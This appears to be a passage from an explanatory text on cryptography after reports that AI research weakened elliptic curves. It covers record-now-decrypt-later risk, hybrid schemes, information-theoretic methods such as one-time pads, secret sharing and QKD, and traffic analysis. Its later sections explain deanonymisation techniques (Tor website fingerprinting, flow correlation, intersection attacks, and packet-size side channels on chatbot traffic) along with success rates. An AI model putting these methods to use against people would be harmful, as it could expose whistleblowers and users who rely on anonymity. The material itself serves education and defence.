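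Several experts suspect that the weaknesses are in elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, bases this on a list of algorithms the NSA told operators to look for in their systems. The list includes the popular 256-bit curves P-256 and Curve25519, but not the larger curves P-384 and P-521, or RSA. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a quantum attack would not be a significant new threat without news of a much better quantum computer. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm missing from its approved list isn't necessarily insecure.

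Other evidence is second-hand. According to Soghoian, the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says it was briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, also suspects P-256 but acknowledges that no public paper explains what is wrong with it. A weakness in 256-bit curves is therefore the most plausible explanation, but nobody with direct knowledge has publicly confirmed it.

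Even if it is right, "broken" could mean very different things. Cryptographers call a scheme broken once an attack beats the security it was supposed to have, however much computation the attack takes. If P-256 took 2¹⁰⁰ steps to break instead of 2¹²⁸, the imaginary machine described earlier would need about 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps, it would need two weeks. Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" might describe an attack that is possible now but too expensive for most organisations. A government might still be able to afford such an attack and use it against a dissident.

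### Traffic recorded today

An adversary can copy encrypted messages now and read them once it has a better attack. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. Suppose an adversary recorded every connection between the nurse and her hospital in 2024, including the exchanges in which her browser and the site agreed on keys. If those exchanges used only P-256 and a practical attack on it becomes available in 2032, the adversary can work out each AES key and read her medical messages.

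The hospital can't prevent this by upgrading in 2031, because the adversary already has its copy. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple inequality. If x is the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption and z the number of years until someone can break it, some data will be exposed if

x + y > z

A diagnosis might need to stay secret for 40 years. If a hospital takes four years to replace its encryption, the old encryption would have to last 44 years to protect a diagnosis sent just before the switch. A card payment needs protection for much less time because the card will expire.

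Unlike breaking encryption, forging digital signatures doesn't work retroactively. An adversary who learns to forge them in 2032 can impersonate the hospital from then on, but can't impersonate it in 2024. Organisations have therefore usually replaced their key exchange before their signatures. Valsorda argues that signatures have become urgent too, because an attack on elliptic curves might arrive well before a large quantum computer. Signatures are also harder to replace than key exchange, since a system stays open to forgery as long as it accepts any old keys.

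### Hybrids, margins and replacement

A hybrid scheme runs two key exchanges based on different mathematics, then mixes their results into one key:

K = H(K₁, K₂)

Here H is a hash function, and K₁ might come from an elliptic curve and K₂ from ML-KEM. An adversary who learns K₁ but not K₂ still can't calculate K. If each half had a 10% chance of failing within 30 years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. But a single capable analyst might break both, so the real chance could be much higher.

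Hybrids are already common. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, usually alongside an older algorithm. The most widely available combination pairs ML-KEM with Curve25519. If Valsorda is right, AI research cast doubt on both algorithms within a few days. The doubts are unequal, since the lattice attack needs far too much computation to be practical and the computation needed to attack the curve is unknown, but they weaken the argument for relying on just these two. CIRG wants NIST to standardise additional schemes based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

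Larger security margins protect against an adversary who improves an attack without making it efficient. An idea that halves the exponent, like Shanks's, would reduce 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, which a well-funded adversary could manage, but it would reduce 2²⁵⁶ steps only to 2¹²⁸. CIRG therefore recommends the highest security level that each application can support. A larger margin adds very little protection against an efficient attack, such as Shor's on RSA.

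Organisations also need to be able to replace an algorithm quickly when it fails. Many don't know which algorithms their equipment uses, and some devices can't be updated at all. Otto reports that a 2026 executive order moved US federal agencies' deadline for completing the switch to post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to 2030, and that Google has set a 2029 deadline for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

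Soghoian warns that a rushed migration could take important systems offline, and Ryan points out that organisations can expose data through mistakes when changing keys and settings. The danger is greatest for organisations that have never listed what they use, so an inventory is a sensible first step. A hospital could then start by upgrading the connections that carry medical records, using a hybrid that its software already supports.

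### Whether machine scrutiny makes encryption safer

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that using AI to search for weaknesses makes encryption stronger, because trust in a scheme grows as attempts to break it fail. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The attack on HAWK is a good example of how such searches should work, since the model found the flaw before NIST had standardised the scheme. CIRG likewise treats Anthropic's failure to find better attacks on generic lattices as meaningful evidence that they are secure.

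A failed attack is useful evidence of a system's security only if others know how hard the attacker tried. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. The companies are withholding the methods behind the undisclosed weaknesses. This makes the methods harder for adversaries to copy, but it also prevents outside cryptographers from checking how far the damage extends. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA has already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography. The agency reportedly proposed that researchers who continue such work hold security clearances and show it their findings first. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret.

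The discoveries also weaken an older argument for trusting encryption. People trusted RSA (1977) and elliptic-curve cryptography (1985) largely because experts had attacked them for decades without much success. If unreleased models found a serious flaw in either within months, those decades of failed attacks were weaker evidence of security than they seemed. Today's models have found no practical attack on ML-KEM, but that may be equally weak evidence that later models won't.

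Finding a weakness early helps only if defenders can act before an adversary uses it. They can abandon a scheme that nobody has adopted yet. If the scheme has protected messages for years, a warning lets them protect future messages, but not those an adversary has already recorded.

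## Which secrets are safe whatever the adversary can compute?

Some secrets, like the blacked-out digit described earlier, are safe from any amount of analysis because the adversary's data doesn't contain them. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. Such schemes exist for messages, stored secrets, joint calculations, database searches and anonymous announcements, but they all either require more resources than ordinary encryption or depend on certain people not working together.

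### The one-time pad

Suppose a nurse wants to send her sister the code of a safe, 2719. When they last met, they each wrote down the same four random digits, 6054, and showed them to nobody. The nurse adds this key to the code digit by digit, drops any tens, and sends the result, 8763. Her sister subtracts the key the same way and gets 2719.

An eavesdropper can try all 10,000 keys, but this only produces all 10,000 codes. The key 7539 would give 1234, the key 8763 would give 0000, and nothing in the message favours one over another. To prove this in general, let m be a possible message of n digits and c the encrypted version. Exactly one key turns m into c, and all 10ⁿ keys are equally likely, so P(c | m) = 10⁻ⁿ for every m. The overall probability P(c) is therefore also 10⁻ⁿ, and Bayes' rule gives

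P(m | c) = P(c | m) · P(m) / P(c) = P(m)

The eavesdropper's probability for each message is the same as before the interception. Shannon called this perfect secrecy.

The pad doesn't hide a message's length, so the sisters should add filler to make "yes" and "no" equally long. It doesn't prevent tampering either. If an adversary changes 8763 to 9763, the receiving sister will read 3719. The sisters can detect tampering by adding a short authentication code, which uses a little more of the key and also resists unlimited computing power.

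Shannon proved that no scheme can achieve perfect secrecy with less key than this. Write M, K and C for the message, the key and the encrypted message. Perfect secrecy means that H(M|C) = H(M), and the receiver can read the message only if H(M|C,K) = 0. Therefore

H(M) = H(M|C) ≤ H(M,K|C) = H(K|C) + H(M|C,K) = H(K|C) ≤ H(K)

To keep a message secret from an adversary with unlimited computing power, the key must contain at least as much uncertainty as the message. A 128-bit key falls far short for most messages. Shannon estimated that the patterns in English make about 2.3 bits per letter predictable, so an unlimited adversary would need only about 55 letters of encrypted English to identify a 128-bit key. AES protects longer messages only because nobody can search through that many possible keys.

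Two people who can meet can share a one-time pad fairly easily. A one-terabyte drive of random data would cover ten billion 100-character messages, or about three months of continuous video at a million bits per second. A pad is much less practical for a browser contacting a website its owner has never visited.

The sisters must also destroy each part of the key after using it. Suppose the nurse reuses 6054 to send a second code, 3142, as 9196. Subtracting one encrypted message from the other cancels the key:

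8763 − 9196 → 9677, which equals 2719 − 3142

An adversary who learns either code can now work out the other. If both texts are in English, the adversary can guess a likely word in one and check whether the other becomes readable at the same place. An adversary who predicts English better can separate the texts more easily, so skill matters again. Soviet officials reused pages of their pads during the Second World War, and American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 of the messages.

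### Splitting a secret among several people

A person who keeps a secret in one place can lose it or have it stolen. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret so that some number of people can recover it together, but any smaller group learns nothing. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three friends should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 3, and forms the line

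f(x) = 5 + 3x

All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The friends receive f(1) = 8, f(2) = 0 and f(3) = 3.

The first two friends can subtract their shares to find the slope, 0 − 8 = −8, which is 3 after adding 11. Subtracting the slope from f(1) gives the secret, f(0) = 8 − 3 = 5. But the first friend alone knows only that f(1) = 8. The slope would be 8 if the secret were 0, and 10 if it were 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the owner chose the slope at random, so the share reveals nothing about the secret.

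To require three people instead of two, the owner uses a curve with an x² term, and larger groups need higher powers of x. Each share must be at least as large as the secret, which takes little storage for a password but much more for a film archive. Any two of these three friends can collude to learn the secret, and if two of them lose their shares, nobody can recover it. A friend can also lie about a share. If the second friend reports 1 instead of 0, the first two will calculate a secret of 4, though checking against the third friend's share would reveal that something was wrong.

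### Calculating with secrets

People can also use multiparty computation to calculate with shared secrets without revealing them. Suppose one ward had 5 medication errors and another had 2. The second ward uses the line 2 + 4x and gives the same three friends the shares 6, 10 and 3. Each friend adds the two shares they hold.

| | First friend | Second friend | Third friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
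| Share of 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Product | 4 | 0 | 9 |

The sums lie on the line 7 + 7x, so any two friends can recover the total of 7, but no single friend has learned either ward's figure.

Multiplication is harder because multiplying two lines gives a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to find. From all three products the friends can calculate 3 · 4 − 3 · 0 + 9 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 10, or 5 · 2, when divided by 11. In a longer calculation they would share their products again in a way that restores a straight line. If t friends may collude, the original curves have degree t and their product has degree 2t, so finding it takes 2t + 1 people and the colluders must be a minority.

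Computers can perform any calculation as a series of additions and multiplications, so this method works for any calculation. In 1988 two teams of cryptographers proved that it remains secure against unlimited computing power if each pair of participants has a private channel. When some participants may disobey the instructions, more than two-thirds must be honest, or more than half if everyone can also broadcast to the whole group and accepts a tiny chance of error. The main drawback is the amount of communication. In the basic method, every multiplication requires each participant to send a number to each of the others, which takes 90 messages with ten participants.

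The result itself can still give someone away, because participants who collude can use a differencing attack on it. Differential privacy could limit this.

### Searching a database without revealing the search

A search can reveal as much as a medical record. Private information retrieval lets someone fetch an item from a database without the database's operator learning which one. In 1995 Chor, Goldreich, Kushilevitz and Sudan showed how to do this with two servers that hold identical copies. Suppose the database is

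| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nurse wants item 3. She tosses a coin for each item to choose a random subset, say {1, 3, 6}, and sends it to the first server. She sends the second server the same subset with item 3 removed, or added if it wasn't there, so here it gets {1, 6}. Each server replies 1 if an odd number of the items in its subset equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The first replies 0 and the second replies 1. Since the subsets differ only in item 3, different replies mean that item 3 is 1.

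Each server receives a subset in which every item had a 50% chance of appearing, whatever the nurse wanted. But if the two servers compare subsets, they can identify the item that differs. For an encyclopedia with a million articles, the nurse must send each server a million bits, and each server must process about half the encyclopedia to answer her. Later schemes send much less. Chor and colleagues proved that with a single server, no method that hides the search from an unlimited adversary can send less data than downloading the entire database.

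### Announcing something anonymously

Sometimes the secret is who sent a message. In 1988 David Chaum described three cryptographers at a restaurant who learn that someone has paid for their dinner. They want to know whether one of them or the NSA paid, without exposing a colleague who wants to stay anonymous.

Each pair of the three cryptographers tosses a coin that the third can't see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins she can see match, and anyone who paid says the opposite of the truth. Each coin affects two announcements, so if everyone tells the truth, the number who say "different" is even. If it is odd, one of them paid.

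Suppose Bea paid, and that Anna and Bea's coin is heads, Bea and Cleo's is tails, and Cleo and Anna's is heads. Anna truthfully says "same", Bea falsely says "same" and Cleo truthfully says "different". Anna now knows that one of the others paid, but she hasn't seen the coin they share. If it was tails, Bea lied, and if it was heads, Cleo lied. Both are equally likely, so Anna can only guess. But if Anna and Cleo collude, they know both of Bea's coins and can tell that she lied.

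A larger group can send whole messages by repeating this for each bit. If every pair shares coins, an adversary must corrupt everyone except the sender to identify her with certainty, but 100 people would need 4,950 coin tosses per bit. Only one person can send at a time because two lies cancel out, so a saboteur can ruin everyone's messages by lying at random. A sender's style or knowledge can also still reveal who she is.

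### When the adversary hears everything

The cryptographers' coin tosses are hidden from the eavesdropper. In *Cryptogenography*, Brody, Jakobsen and colleagues (2014) asked how well a group can hide a source when it has no private channels or keys and the eavesdropper has unlimited computing power. One member, chosen at random, knows a secret bit. The group succeeds only if it announces the right bit and the eavesdropper names the wrong person as its source.

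With two members, Alice and Bob, saying nothing and guessing the bit succeeds a quarter of the time. Brody and colleagues found a method that succeeds a third of the time:

1. Alice decides at random who will speak. If she knows the secret, she speaks with probability 1/3. Otherwise she speaks with probability 2/3. If she doesn't speak, Bob does.
2. The speaker announces the secret if they know it, and a random bit if they don't.

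If Alice speaks, there are three equally likely explanations: she knew the bit, she guessed it right, or she guessed it wrong. When the announced bit is right, only the first two remain, so Eve has a 50% chance of naming the right person. The announced bit is right two-thirds of the time, so the chance that it is right and Eve names the wrong person is one-third.

Brody and colleagues proved that two people can succeed at most 37.5% of the time. Doerr and Künnemann (2016), in *Improved Protocols and Hardness Results for the Two-Player Cryptogenography Problem*, proved that the best possible rate is between 33.84% and 36.72%. The simplest method they found that beats one-third can take 16 rounds of messages. Larger groups can succeed more than 56% of the time, but no group can reach 75%. These limits also apply to any method that a more capable analyst discovers.

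Several leakers can be harder to identify than one. Jakobsen (2014), in *Information Theoretical Cryptogenography*, imagines that in 2084 a supercomputer called Eve rules the world. It sees everything and can break any cipher, but may execute a suspected plotter only if it is more than 95% sure. A hundred Londoners know the password that would shut Eve down, which is the name of a museum, and they all visit that museum on an agreed day. The operator can infer the password from the unusual number of visitors, but many of the visitors are there by chance, so Eve can't be sure enough about anyone to execute them.

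Jakobsen measures the suspicion that falls on a person as −log₂(1 − c), where c is Eve's probability that the person is leaking. A suspicion of 1 bit means 50% and a suspicion of 4.3 bits means 95%. He proved that a message can't reveal more information about the secret than it adds, on average, to its sender's suspicion. If the leakers are a small part of a very large crowd, the most that each can reliably reveal while keeping Eve's probability at or below c is

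−log₂(1 − c)/c − log₂ e

A leaker can reveal about 3.1 bits if they accept up to 95% suspicion, or 0.56 bits if they accept up to 50%. Leaking a 40-bit password would take about 13 leakers at the 95% limit, or 72 at the 50% limit. The rest of the crowd doesn't have to cooperate or even know about the plan, as long as its behaviour is random enough. A lone whistleblower can't safely leak a long document this way, because it contains far more bits than one person can safely reveal.

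### Keys made of light

Quantum key distribution (QKD) delivers a key for a one-time pad without a courier. In the first version, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, the sender encodes random bits in single photons, the particles of light. For each photon, she randomly chooses an upright or diagonal encoding, and the receiver randomly chooses which of the two to measure. Measuring the wrong one gives a random bit and destroys the original. The sender and receiver then publicly compare which encodings they used and keep the bits for which their choices matched.

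An eavesdropper who measures each photon and sends on a replacement will choose the wrong encoding half the time, which makes about a quarter of the users' kept bits disagree. If the users compare 50 of their kept bits, the chance that they find no errors is less than one in a million. Full security proofs cover any attack that quantum physics allows.

The users also need to be sure they are talking to each other, or an adversary in the middle can make a separate key with each of them. They can authenticate their messages with a short secret they already share, so QKD turns a short key into a longer one. If they use ordinary digital signatures instead, the signatures only have to be unforgeable during the exchange, because forging one later doesn't reveal the key.

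Distance is the main practical problem. An ordinary optical fibre loses about 99% of its light every 100 km, and Shen (2026), in *量子通信从“点对点”走向“网络化”*, explains that equipment can't amplify a single photon because quantum physics forbids copying it. In twin-field QKD, both users send light to a station halfway between them, so each signal travels only half the distance. *The finite key effect of side-channel-secure quantum key distribution beyond post-selection technique* (2026) cites 2023 experiments of this kind over 1,000 and 1,002 km.

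Longer networks usually rely on trusted relays. China's line between Beijing and Shanghai, which is more than 2,000 km long, uses them, and so does the shorter link described in *Deployed trusted-node quantum key distribution over 300 km* (2026). Each relay decrypts the key and encrypts it again for the next stretch, so an adversary who controls one relay can read every key that passes through it.

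### Buying the equipment from an enemy

The original proof assumes that the devices work exactly as designed. Device-independent QKD drops most of this assumption, and *The ultimate physical limits of privacy*, a 2014 article by the physicists Artur Ekert and Renato Renner, discusses the limits of this approach. *Quantum cryptography* (2014), a university's account of the article, says of the devices, "imagine that you buy them from your enemy".

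The users test the devices with a game. In each round, each user asks their device a random question, 0 or 1, and the device answers 0 or 1. The devices win if their answers match, unless both questions are 1, in which case the answers must differ. Suppose the manufacturer had stored all the answers in advance. If the stored answers match for the three pairs of questions where they should, they also match when both questions are 1, so the devices lose that round. They can therefore win at most 75% of the time. Devices that share entangled particles, whose measurements are linked in a way no stored answers can imitate, can win about 85% of the time. If the devices win often enough, the manufacturer can't know all their answers, and the users can turn those answers into a secret key.

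The users still have to choose questions the adversary can't fully predict, and stop the devices from sending answers out of the room. Renner and a collaborator showed that some slightly random choices can be turned into completely random ones, so even an adversary who partly manipulates the users may fail.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) linked two trapped atoms by fibre in *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*. Their devices' score corresponds to winning about 83% of rounds. *A building block of quantum repeaters for scalable quantum networks* (2026) reports similar distances with trapped ions. Meiers, Haen and colleagues (2026) simplified the equipment at one end in *An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km*, measuring the photon directly instead of storing its state in a second atom.

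The table compares these experiments with two others from 2026. *1-Mbps Twin-Field Quantum Key Distribution over 200 km* used the design with a station in the middle. *Experimental Measurement-Device-Independent Quantum Key distribution with Flawed State-Preparation over 300 km* removed the need to trust the detectors and allowed for flaws in the light sources.

| Type of QKD | Fibre | Secret key |
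|---|---|---|
| Twin-field | 200 km | 1 million bits per second |
| Untrusted detectors, flawed sources | 152 km | 23.9 bits per second |
| Untrusted detectors, flawed sources | 304 km | possible with unlimited data; 254 km with limited data |
| Device-independent, two atoms | 11 km | 0.06 bits per second |
| Device-independent, two atoms | 100 km | possible with unlimited data |
| Device-independent, atom and photon | 25 km | an estimated 69 bits from about four days of measurement |

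Lu and colleagues ran their 11 km experiment for 624 hours and estimated that it could yield 135,300 bits of key, enough to encrypt about 17,000 characters with a one-time pad. Both devices were in the same laboratory, connected by a spool of fibre, and weren't far enough apart to rule out ordinary signals passing between them during a measurement. Meiers and colleagues didn't claim device-independent security or produce a final key. Device-independent QKD therefore works in principle over city-scale distances, but it is still too slow for anything but short messages.

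Security agencies advise most organisations not to rely on any kind of quantum key distribution (QKD). The French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies say in their joint *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution* (January 2024) that it is currently practical only in niche cases. Writing for the German agency in *QKD security from BSI‘s perspective*, Hemmert (2024) accepts that QKD can in theory be information-theoretically secure, but says the technology isn't mature. The French agency adds in *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?* that spending on QKD shouldn't come at the expense of defending against current attacks, the vast majority of which don't exploit weak cryptography. The NSA doesn't support QKD for national security systems, and the British agency prefers post-quantum cryptography to QKD, according to Technopolis Group's *Study on Quantum Key Distribution’s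 cyber security implications* (2026).

This is sensible advice for a hospital that needs to protect thousands of connections from today's attackers. It is less convincing for a secret that has to survive any future mathematical discovery, because post-quantum cryptography depends on problems that such a discovery could make easy to solve. But an organisation with such a secret can often send the key by courier. A one-terabyte drive holds as much key as the 200 km twin-field link would produce in three months. QKD's advantage over a courier is that the key doesn't exist until the users need it, so nobody can copy it on the way.

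### Limits that only have to hold once

The cryptographer Ueli Maurer proposed relying on limits to an adversary's storage instead of its computing power. For example, a satellite could broadcast random bits faster than anyone can save them. Two users would use a short shared key to choose 40 positions in the broadcast, then compute one bit of a pad, which is 1 if an odd number of the 40 chosen bits are ones and 0 otherwise. An adversary who saved a random half of the broadcast would have about a one in a trillion (2⁻⁴⁰) chance of having all 40 bits, and if even one were missing, could guess the pad bit no better than chance. Researchers have proved similar results for adversaries who save any kind of summary of the broadcast instead of individual bits.

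The users could even publish their key the next day, because the adversary can't go back and record the parts it missed. But this works only if the adversary can't store the whole broadcast as it is sent. A satellite sending a trillion bits per second would produce about 11 petabytes a day, which a large data centre could easily save. The users also need equipment that can keep up with the broadcast.

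*Information Theoretically Secure Databases* applies a similar idea to stored records. The database hides each bit of a record as a combination of the bits at several secret positions, and regularly replaces its entire contents with new random bits that give the same combinations. A virus with unlimited computing power then learns almost nothing about a record, as long as it can't save or send out too much between replacements. The protection ends when the owner reads the record, because the virus can see which positions she asks for.

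Elections need secrecy that lasts for decades. Some online voting systems publish every encrypted ballot so that anyone can check the count, but if someone breaks the encryption in 2050, everyone will be able to see how their neighbours voted. Systems with everlasting privacy publish a commitment to each vote instead. In a toy version, a voter with vote v (1 for yes, 0 for no) picks a random number r from 0 to 10 and publishes

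2ᵛ · 3ʳ, keeping only the remainder after division by 23

A yes with r = 5 gives 486, which leaves a remainder of 3. A no with r = 1 also gives 3. Each possible published number fits one value of r for yes and one for no, so even an adversary with unlimited computing power can't tell which vote the number hides. Multiplying all the commitments gives a commitment to the total, which lets the public check the result.

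The drawback is that the count is only computationally secure. A voter who knows that 3 is the remainder of 2⁸ can find a second value of r and pass off a yes as a no. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody should be able to find this exponent, which is called a discrete logarithm. Someone who learns to find discrete logarithms in 2050 can't change an election that ended decades earlier, and the votes stay secret. But the officials who count the votes still need each voter's v and r. If voters send these over ordinary encrypted connections, an adversary who recorded the traffic may eventually decrypt it and read the votes, so the guarantee of secrecy often covers only the public record.

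### What all these schemes need

These proofs hold however intelligent the adversary is, provided the randomness is real. If a program generates a long pad from a 256-bit seed, the pad contains at most 256 bits of uncertainty, and by Shannon's bound it can't perfectly hide a message longer than that. The same problem would undermine Shamir's slope, the random subset in a database search and the cryptographers' coins.

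Keys and shares also have to arrive safely. If the nurse sends three shares of her password through an ordinary messaging app, an adversary who records all three messages and later breaks the app's encryption can reconstruct the password. She could hand over the shares in person, but few online services can do that with their customers.

Most of these schemes also need separate parties who won't collude, and no theorem can guarantee that. Two servers with different names may belong to the same cloud company, and a court may be able to order both to hand over their logs. An adversary who can't calculate a secret may still be able to bribe, deceive or hack the people who hold it. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. A secret that any two of three holders can recover then has a 2.8% chance of exposure. If recovery takes any five of nine, the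 chance falls to 0.09%.

That calculation fails if all nine holders keep their shares on the same model of phone, because one flaw could expose every share. Every scheme here needs some trustworthy devices. Even device-independent QKD, which can work with measuring equipment bought from an enemy, needs a room that no signal can leave and a computer that keeps the finished key secret.

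## How could an adversary get around sound mathematics?

An adversary who can't break a message's encryption can read the message before the sender encrypts it or after the recipient decrypts it, or work out a lot from its size and timing. Suppose the nurse uses an encrypted messaging app to tell a journalist that her hospital is hiding medication errors. Her phone encrypts the message, and only the journalist's phone can decrypt it. The table follows the message, assuming nobody ever breaks the encryption.

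| Where the message is | Readable there? | Traces it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Her phone, as she types | yes | a draft; new words in the keyboard's dictionary |
| Her phone, after she sends it | yes | chat history, and often a backup |
| The network she is using | no | the time, size and destination of each packet |
| The app company's server | no | which account contacted which, and when |
| The journalist's phone | yes | a preview on the locked screen; a second history and backup |
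| The journalist | yes | notes, screenshots and memory |

The encryption protects the message in only two of these six places, and even there it does not protect metadata, which is data about a communication other than its content.

### Recognising a website from its traffic

Traffic analysis is the use of metadata to work out who is communicating, or what about. The nurse could make it harder with Tor, a network that about 3 million people use each day. Her browser sends its traffic through three relays, most of them run by volunteers, with a layer of encryption for each. The first relay's operator can see her internet address and the last relay's operator can see which website she visits, but neither can see both.

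Her hospital can see that she is using Tor and record the pattern of packets. A page with sixty photographs produces different bursts of traffic from a page of plain text. In website fingerprinting, the adversary loads a list of pages many times over Tor, trains a program on the traffic patterns, and uses it to compare the target's traffic with them. The program can recognise only the pages on that list.

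Researchers have long disputed how well website fingerprinting works outside the laboratory. The first large study with real Tor traffic found it effective only for short lists of sites. In *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) argue that the earlier study weakened the attack by training on traffic from the last relay. They ran a first relay and recorded real users' packet patterns, without addresses, as background traffic. Their own computers visited 103 chosen pages. The best program, trained on visits from Australia and tested on visits from Canada, recognised 92% of visits to those pages. When one visit in eleven was to a chosen page, 96% of the program's identifications were correct. An adversary between the user and the first relay, where the hospital would be, did nearly as well.

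Two newer programs that had scored best on laboratory data recognised 3% and 0.4% of the Canadian visits, because they relied on timing, which differs between networks. Their accuracy recovered when the training data included both countries, so an adversary could avoid the problem by collecting examples on the target's own network.

If only one visit in a thousand were to a listed page, precision would fall to the point where about 21% of the program's alarms would be right, because Shadbeh and colleagues' figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.34% of other visits. The listed visits also came from automated browsers loading one page at a time, and real people's visits may be harder to recognise. The attack is therefore a poor way to search all Tor users for readers of one website, but a hospital with thirty suspects could watch each for weeks.

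### Matching both ends

An adversary who can watch traffic both entering and leaving Tor can link a user to a website without a list of pages. If a burst of packets leaves the nurse's computer and a similar burst reaches a newspaper's website a moment later, the two probably belong together. Tor's designers acknowledged this weakness from the start. According to *MUFFLER* (2025), a program called DeepCorr matched the two ends with 96% accuracy in its developers' tests.

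In those tests, every traffic flow had a match. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InstantCoFFEA*, simulated an adversary whose relays provide about 1% of Tor's bandwidth. In ten minutes it would see 13,889 flows entering and 36,300 leaving, and only 352 of the 504 million possible pairs would be real. Their program's average precision across all levels of recall was 0.96 in the laboratory setting and 0.53 in the realistic one.

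They also estimated how many of Tor's circuits, the routes through three relays, different adversaries could observe at both ends.

| Adversary | Circuits visible at both ends |
|---|---|
| Relays with 1% of Tor's bandwidth | 0.02% |
| Relays with 2% of Tor's bandwidth | 0.09% |
| The best-placed single network operator | 2.9% |
| Amsterdam's internet exchange | 12.9% |

An intelligence agency that combined several of these positions would see more, but the simulation didn't cover that. Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. With one graphics card, the program compared 200,000 flows at each end in under three minutes. *RECTor* (Wu, Divakaran and colleagues, 2025) describes another fast method, designed to work even when the adversary records only part of the traffic.

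### Who was online?

An adversary can also combine many uncertain observations of the same person. Suppose the nurse posts anonymously through Tor, and each time a post appears, the adversary lists everyone connected. She is on every list. As with the Netflix records, each extra observation rules out most of the remaining candidates. If each of 3 million other users has a 10% chance of being online at any moment, she is probably the only one left after seven posts. Researchers call this an intersection attack. The attack would take longer if many other users worked the same night shifts.

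Few adversaries can see everyone who uses Tor, but an employer or university needs to see only its own network. In 2013 a Harvard student used Tor to email a hoax bomb threat. Investigators didn't have to break Tor's encryption or match any packets, because the university's records showed that he had connected to Tor shortly beforehand, and he confessed when the police questioned him.

### What it costs to hide in a crowd

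Designers can defend against traffic analysis by delaying messages or sending extra ones. A mix, which David Chaum proposed in 1981, is a server that collects messages from many people, changes their appearance with encryption, and sends them on in a different order. If five messages arrive per second and the mix holds each for 20 seconds on average, it contains about 100 at a time, and an observer can't easily tell which incoming message became which outgoing one. If traffic falls to one message every two seconds, the mix contains only about ten. Cover traffic, meaning dummy messages that look real, keeps that number high at quiet times.

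In 2018 Das and colleagues proved that a network can have at most two of strong anonymity, low delay and low bandwidth use, a result known as the anonymity trilemma. *On the Complexity of Anonymous Communication Through Public Networks* (2019) notes that this holds even if the adversary only watches.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose 10,000 people each send one real message every 10,000 seconds, at different times, and the adversary can watch every connection. If the network delivers each message within d seconds, its sender must be someone who sent something in the last d seconds. If each person sends k messages for every real one (counting the real one), k messages enter the network per second, so at most d · k people could be the sender. To keep all 10,000 under equal suspicion, the network needs

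d · k ≥ 10,000

| Longest delay | Messages sent for each real one |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 10,000 |
| 10 seconds | 1,000 |
| 100 seconds | 100 |
| 2.8 hours | 1 |

The dining-cryptographers method is like the first row, because everyone transmits all the time. Tor has neither long delays nor much cover traffic, so it is fast enough for browsing but vulnerable to someone who watches both ends of a connection. People willing to hide among only 100 others could have a 10-second delay and send only ten messages for each real one, but an intersection attack would quickly shrink that group.

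The minimum overhead depends on what the network has to hide. *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (2020) compares several proofs of such minimums and finds that the required overhead drops considerably under a weaker definition of privacy. Existing mix networks make different compromises. Piotrowska (2021), in *Studying the anonymity trilemma with a discrete-event mix network simulator*, compares three of them, including the one her employer, Nym, was building.

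Neither a more capable analyst nor a more capable designer can get around these limits. If everyone sends one equal-sized packet per second around the clock, the traffic pattern is the same whether or not the nurse is writing to anyone, but very few people would pay to send that much data.

### Side channels

A side channel is an unintended effect of a computation, such as its duration, power use or sound, that depends on the secret. A security proof doesn't cover such effects if its model leaves them out. For example, a lock with a four-digit code might check the digits in order and stop at the first wrong one. Someone who can time the refusals can work out each digit separately, in at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. The designer can fix this by making every check take equally long, but can fix only the leaks someone has noticed.

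Encrypted chatbot conversations have a side channel too. The usual encryption hides a packet's contents but adds a constant amount to its length, and many chatbots send their answers a word or so at a time. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained programs to recognise one topic, whether money laundering is legal, from the sizes and timing of these packets. They collected answers from 28 models to 100 phrasings of that question and about 11,700 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 20% of the conversations on this topic without any false alarms, in traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is about it.

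That projection has the same weakness as the earlier one for rare account matches. The test used 11,700 unrelated questions, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate so high that only about 7% of flagged conversations would be about the topic. But the attack improved with more training data, and an eavesdropper could watch the same person for months.

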